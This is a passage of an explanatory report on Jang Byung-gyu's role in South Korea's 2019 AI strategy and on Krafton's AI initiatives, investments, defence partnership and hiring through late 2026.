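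Lee's main policy on working hours, however, is to reduce them. He campaigned on cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 36 without loss of pay, and on bringing the yearly average below the OECD's by 2030, according to *South Korea's 4.5-day workweek plan stirs business backlash* (Ahn, 2025). The government planned to start with tax credits and wage subsidies for companies that volunteered. Business groups object to the cost, and in September 2026 they were still asking the Assembly to ease the 52-hour limit. Seven years after the committee's request, neither Jang's exemption for skilled people nor the committee's milder version has become a general rule.

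### Did Jang shape the National AI Strategy?

On 28 October 2019, in the same month as the recommendations, Moon announced an AI initiative at a developers' conference and promised a full strategy by the end of the year. The strategy followed in December, while Jang was still chairman. The timing makes it look likely that the recommendations influenced the strategy, and its general approach is close to Jang's. The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls companies the "main player" in making the industry competitive and the government a "supporter".

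But most of the measures that match have an earlier origin:

- **The state's role.** The ministries' 2017 response plan had already put private companies in the lead, though Jang may have helped to keep the idea alive.
- **Talent.** Moon promised new university majors in high-technology fields and permission for professors to hold company posts at the same time. He described these as additions to existing policies, which included graduate schools of AI. The 2017 plan had also set a target for training specialists.
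- **Data.** The strategy promised to open the contents of ten big-data platforms and raise the number of datasets on them from 1,500 to 45,000 by 2030. The ministries' data and AI plan of January 2019 had already announced the ten platforms, along with 100 data centres to supply them and 1,640 vouchers a year to help small companies buy or process data. The new element was a voucher for companies to buy AI products.
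- **Regulation.** Moon promised to "approve first, regulate later". This shares Jang's impatience with old rules, but leaves out the negotiation that came first in a hackathon.
- **Working hours.** None of the strategy's nine headings concerns a looser working week. The one about labour promises an "inclusive job safety network".

Working hours are the best test of whether the recommendations drove the strategy, because Jang was furthest from the government on that request. If the recommendations had driven it, some trace of that request should appear among the strategy's main aims. On the other points, the government could have written the same strategy without him.

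The strategy also appears to have come from the ministries. The science minister, Choi Ki-young, wrote the foreword and presented the strategy as the government's way of making Moon's initiative concrete. Its passage on earlier policies lists the founding of the committee and strategies for AI research, data, semiconductors and 5G networks, but not the October recommendations. Jang may still have influenced drafts or persuaded officials in private. The committee had backed data, networks and AI as priorities since 2018, and Moon credited it with choosing them. That is better evidence of influence than the timing in 2019, though it concerns the committee as a whole.

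The state also planned to do a great deal as a "supporter". It planned to spend 1.7 trillion won on data, networks and AI in 2020, about 50% more than the year before. It would offer computing power to 800 organisations, up from 200, and build a 394 billion won AI cluster in the city of Gwangju. One project would let companies develop airport identification systems using 90 million items of facial data held by the justice ministry. In choosing the city, the project and the data, the state was doing some directing as well as supporting.

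The government then made the committee its national AI committee, but Jang left soon afterwards. Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* that the third-term members, appointed in March 2020 under Yoon Sung-ro, included more AI specialists and had an average age of 45. When news of the committee's closure came in 2022, the former telecoms executive Shin Yun-sik argued in *Expand — not dismantle — the committee* that the government should strengthen it instead.

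### What remains in 2026

In February, the current National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 that aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve areas include talent and regulatory reform, so two of the concerns Jang pressed in 2019 are now ordinary government policy. The committee prepared the draft in about 100 meetings over three months, including an overnight debate. The debate recalls the two-day hackathons, although those were held to settle disputes rather than to draft a plan.

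The state has taken on more than Jang's principle suggests. The action plan's areas include a national computing network, AI models, culture, defence and the spread of AI through industry, government and the regions. A council of vice-ministerial AI officers, chaired by the president's senior secretary for AI, took part in the drafting. Companies still build the models, but the government has decided that the country must have them. Some of this may be unavoidable now that computing costs so much, a problem poorly anticipated in an argument centred on talent.

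The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for a national AI plan every three years and for help with research, data and training. It also requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and it places extra duties on suppliers of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. The support is close to what Jang wanted from the state, but the duties apply whether or not the affected parties have reached their own agreement. Neither the act nor the action plan's twelve areas exempt AI researchers from the 52-hour limit, which the Labour Standards Act still governs.

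## What Jang has said and backed on AI at Krafton

At Krafton, Jang does not have to persuade a ministry before money goes into AI, but he does not run the company. Kim Chang-han, whose studio developed *PUBG*, is chief executive and has announced and explained most of Krafton's AI decisions. Jang chairs the board and is the largest shareholder, narrowly ahead of an affiliate of the Chinese company Tencent that owns almost 14%. His position gives him a say in large investments. He has publicly supported the general direction on AI, but that does not make Kim's statements evidence of Jang's views.

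### AI First

Kim declared AI First on 23 October 2025 at the Krafton Live Talk event, according to The Express Tribune's *PUBG developer Krafton announces plans to become an AI-first company* (2025). The policy relies on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can break a goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision. Kim wanted these systems to take over routine work so that employees could spend more time on creative work and difficult problems.

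Krafton would spend about 100 billion won on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) for its shift to AI, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG and Subnautica publisher Krafton says it's transforming into an 'AI-first' company*. It would spend another 30 billion won a year on AI tools and training for staff. Minji (2025) reported that Krafton wanted the change to reach the whole company by late 2026.

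Before AI First, Krafton wrote on its blog that over 90% of its employees used AI for work and that the company paid for tools such as ChatGPT. That figure could include employees who only occasionally used a chatbot for small tasks such as tidying up an email. AI First added a plan to redesign jobs so that software completes whole tasks.

In early 2026 Krafton promoted Kangwook Lee, its head of AI since 2022, to the new post of chief AI officer. Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG publisher Krafton creates new Chief AI Officer executive role* lists Lee's three aims as better gameplay, more efficient operations and new sources of growth. Of these, Jang has talked mostly about growth.

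### What Jang himself has said

Jang told the *Wall Street Journal* on 8 September 2026, Korean time, that AI and intellectual property would come after *PUBG*, according to Jung Seung-won's *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "펍지 다음은 AI·IP 확장"* (2026). For a game company, intellectual property mainly means the games, characters and stories it owns and can turn into sequels or other products.

Krafton has good reason to look beyond *PUBG*. The game brought in more than 1 trillion won of the company's 1.37 trillion won in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Inven Global's *Krafton* (2026). It will be ten years old in March 2027.

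Jang went a little further in his speech to would-be founders on 28 October. Kwak reported him as saying that Krafton was starting new AI businesses in addition to games and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Jang presented these ventures as an example of the speech's main advice, that new possibilities begin when people leave what is comfortable and sometimes give something up. He also spoke of "heritage", by which he meant respecting a creator's original work and building on it. He did not name the new businesses in either Kwak's account or Jeong Jin-sung's for ZDNet Korea.

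On 7 June 2026 Jang met Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, at a *PUBG* fan event in a Seoul internet café. Moon Young-soo reported that Lee was there too, and that Krafton and Nvidia executives discussed working together on AI and robotics.

These are a businessman's statements about where his company might grow. In the accounts of the October speech, Jang doesn't ask the government for anything, although he had spent more than two years advising it on AI. Kwak and Jeong also don't report him saying anything about AI safety, misuse, ethics or the loss of human control. A start-up contest is an unlikely place to raise those subjects, so the omission doesn't show what he thinks about them.

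Krafton's best-documented case of bad judgment involving AI concerns Kim. In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that made the underwater game *Subnautica*, and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio performed well enough. In July 2025 it removed the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, and two founders. They sued, arguing that Krafton wanted to avoid the payment. Krafton said they had neglected their duties and delayed *Subnautica 2*.

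On 16 March 2026 a Delaware judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* (Gioino, 2026) described the ruling the next day. The judge found that Kim had secretly planned to avoid the payment. Against his lawyers' advice, Kim had followed ChatGPT's advice to renegotiate the terms and try to delay the game's release. He declared AI First about three months after the dismissals.

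### From game characters to defence

Krafton's best-known AI product for players is still unfinished. In 2023 the company planned a "Virtual Friend", an AI teammate that could join *PUBG* players as early as 2024, according to Asia Economy's *[AI Revolution](81) Krafton Creating AI for Everyone to Enjoy*. A player might tell it to check a marked place for enemies or hand over a rifle. In July 2026 Krafton was developing a similar character, PUBG Ally.

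At a seminar Kwak attended, Seong Jun-sik, who heads Krafton's research on AI for games, said part of the difficulty is that players dislike a bot that is too good. Krafton is therefore testing a range of skill levels, and it wants a character that people would choose as a partner over one that beats them.

Two less visible uses are already working. One is detecting cheats, such as software that shows a player where enemies are behind a wall. These are hard to catch from game data without video, but Krafton has trained a model to look for signs of them in the data. Seong said the company penalises up to 36,000 accounts a week. That figure indicates the system's scale but not its accuracy, which also depends on how many honest players it flags.

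The other use is in esports broadcasts. When three teams remain, a simple calculation gives each a 33.3% chance of winning. Krafton's model instead estimates which team is better placed, which gives commentators something to discuss before the fighting starts.

The research has become more ambitious. At an event during a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Lee set out three areas of work. Inven Global's *AI for Games* (2026) lists them as game characters, tools for making games, and "world models". A world model learns to generate an environment that responds to a player's actions. It could do some of the work of a game engine, the software that normally runs a game's world.

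Krafton also trains its own language models under the name Raon. It released the full version of Raon-1 mini as open source on 25 November 2026. The model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 4 billion of them at a time to save money and respond faster. Jin Seong-woo (2026) reports in *크래프톤, AI 인재 양성 프로그램 'AI 펠로우십' 5기 모집* that Krafton's researchers have had 98 papers accepted at leading AI conferences. This is good evidence that the company can do serious research, though it is much less clear whether it can sell the results.

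Physical AI is the part of Krafton's AI work furthest from games. The company has a robotics subsidiary, Ludo Robotics, and by spring 2026 it had entered a joint venture for autonomous driving, as Lee Ho-jeong reported for Digital Today. In 2026 it agreed with Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean arms manufacturer, to develop physical AI and set up a joint company.

The headline of Borecraft's *PUBG maker Krafton is an AI defense company now* mentions an investment of up to $1 billion. That is the size of a fund for AI, robotics and defence set up by Hanwha's asset management company. Both partners will invest in it, so the figure is not what Krafton alone has promised. Kim said the joint company could become a global defence technology business like Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. By July, work with Hanwha was getting under way, according to the journalist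 Kim Se-hyun.

A game company has a reasonable case for working in this field. Its characters may have to cross a simulated battlefield, work with teammates and react to surprises, which are some of the problems a robot faces. But a robot has to rely on faulty sensors instead of the clean information a game provides, and its mistakes can injure people. Weapons also raise the question of who decides to use force. Jang's brief mention of physical AI in October shows support for the business in general, and it would be a stretch to read it as a position on autonomous weapons.

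### Jobs

Krafton froze hiring and opened a voluntary resignation programme in late 2025, soon after Kim declared AI First. The chief financial officer, Bae Dong-geun, later put the programme's cost at about 40 billion won, according to Digital Today. That is more than Krafton planned to spend in a year on AI tools and training for staff.

Critics noticed the timing when Lee said, about three months after the freeze, that Krafton used AI "to amplify human imagination and creativity, not replace it". The headline of Borecraft's *Krafton's new chief AI officer says the company 'uses AI'* put this assurance next to the cuts. *Krafton just made AI a boardroom priority* (2026) asked how Krafton would measure Lee's success, since investors want growth while developers want to know whether AI will improve the game or take away their work.

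Lee's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a tool can help every designer in a studio and still let the studio manage with fewer of them. But the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, since a company that depends heavily on one game has other reasons to control its costs.

Later figures suggest that Krafton's workforce grew. Kim Se-hyun reported in July 2026 that the number of people Krafton hired had more than doubled in two years, as it expanded its studios and brought in experienced production leaders, but this figure doesn't subtract departures. Labour costs in the first quarter of 2026 were 86% higher than a year earlier, though acquisitions and severance payments can also raise them.

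On 13 October 2026 Krafton announced its largest open recruitment of new graduates, with places for more than 100 "AI Native" recruits, meaning young people who use AI as a matter of course. Jeong Jin-sung (2026) reports in *크래프톤, 'AI Native' 신입 100명 이상 채용…역대 최대 규모* that applicants take an aptitude test and a test Krafton designed to measure how well they use AI. Successful applicants start in February 2027 and work for five months before the company decides whether to keep them. The places are paid trials, so the number of permanent jobs will not be known until July 2027.

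The six job groups are AI research, technology, support, business, game programming and game design. None is specifically for artists. Han So-young, the head of human resources, said the new AI businesses had increased Krafton's need for people and that the company was widening opportunities for young people. Krafton says it has watched how AI changes work since AI First began and concluded that the best results come from combining experienced staff with people who use AI naturally. It plans to recruit this way every year.

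Since 2022, Krafton has run a fellowship that trains undergraduates in AI research. Fellows now receive 10 million won each, a paid summer internship and access to the company's GPUs. In the first four years, fellows contributed to 24 papers, 21 of which were accepted by major conferences. The fellowship is consistent with Jang's 2019 argument about the importance of talent, but it is Krafton's programme and he has not claimed it as his own idea.

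### The 527 billion won investment

The clearest sign of Jang's backing is the decision on 1 December 2026 by Krafton's board, which he chairs, to invest 527 billion won in new AI business. Moon Young-soo (2026) reports in *크래프톤, AI 신사업에 5270억원 투자…AI 데이터센터 자회사 설립* that 250 billion won will go to a new data-centre subsidiary, Krafton Grid, and 277 billion won to GPUs and related equipment. The total is more than five times the cost of the cluster Kim announced with AI First.

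Kim gave the reasons, saying that the GPUs would speed up research in the short term and that Krafton's own data centres would make it more competitive later. An (2026) reported in *KRAFTON, Which Posted Its Best First-Half Results Ever, "Seeks External Investment for AI"* that Kim had told investors in July that he wanted outside money for language models and world models.

When asked on 10 November when the AI investments would pay off, Kim said he was looking for businesses that could bring in real revenue sooner, even if it was small. Jeong (2026), in *크래프톤, 누적 최대 실적…"신작 확대·펍지 10주년 콘텐츠로 성장 이어간다"*, adds that Krafton would announce its full AI strategy separately. The board approved the spending three weeks later.

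Yoon Hee-sung (2026), in *번 돈 95% 주주환원 크래프톤⋯AI 대규모 투자 '곳간' 부담 커지나*, questions whether Krafton can keep spending at this rate. From January to September 2026, the company generated 527 billion won in free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending. It spent 934 billion won on acquisitions, stakes in other companies, share buybacks and dividends. It has committed about 927 billion won for October 2026 through June 2027, including the AI investment. If free cash flow stays the same, these commitments will exceed it by roughly 400 billion won.

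Third-quarter operating profit also fell 35.5% from a year earlier. Yoon points to a 32.5% drop in PC revenue as *PUBG* offered less paid content, while Jeong mentions costs such as attending the Gamescom trade fair. After the results, analysts complained that nearly three years of investment outside games had produced little financial return. Krafton's shares fell 2.65% the day after the AI decision.

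Krafton can afford a mistake of this size because it has more than 2 trillion won in net cash and had record revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The return is less certain, because the company has committed the money before showing that customers outside games will pay for its models. As the largest shareholder, Jang bears more of that risk than anyone else.
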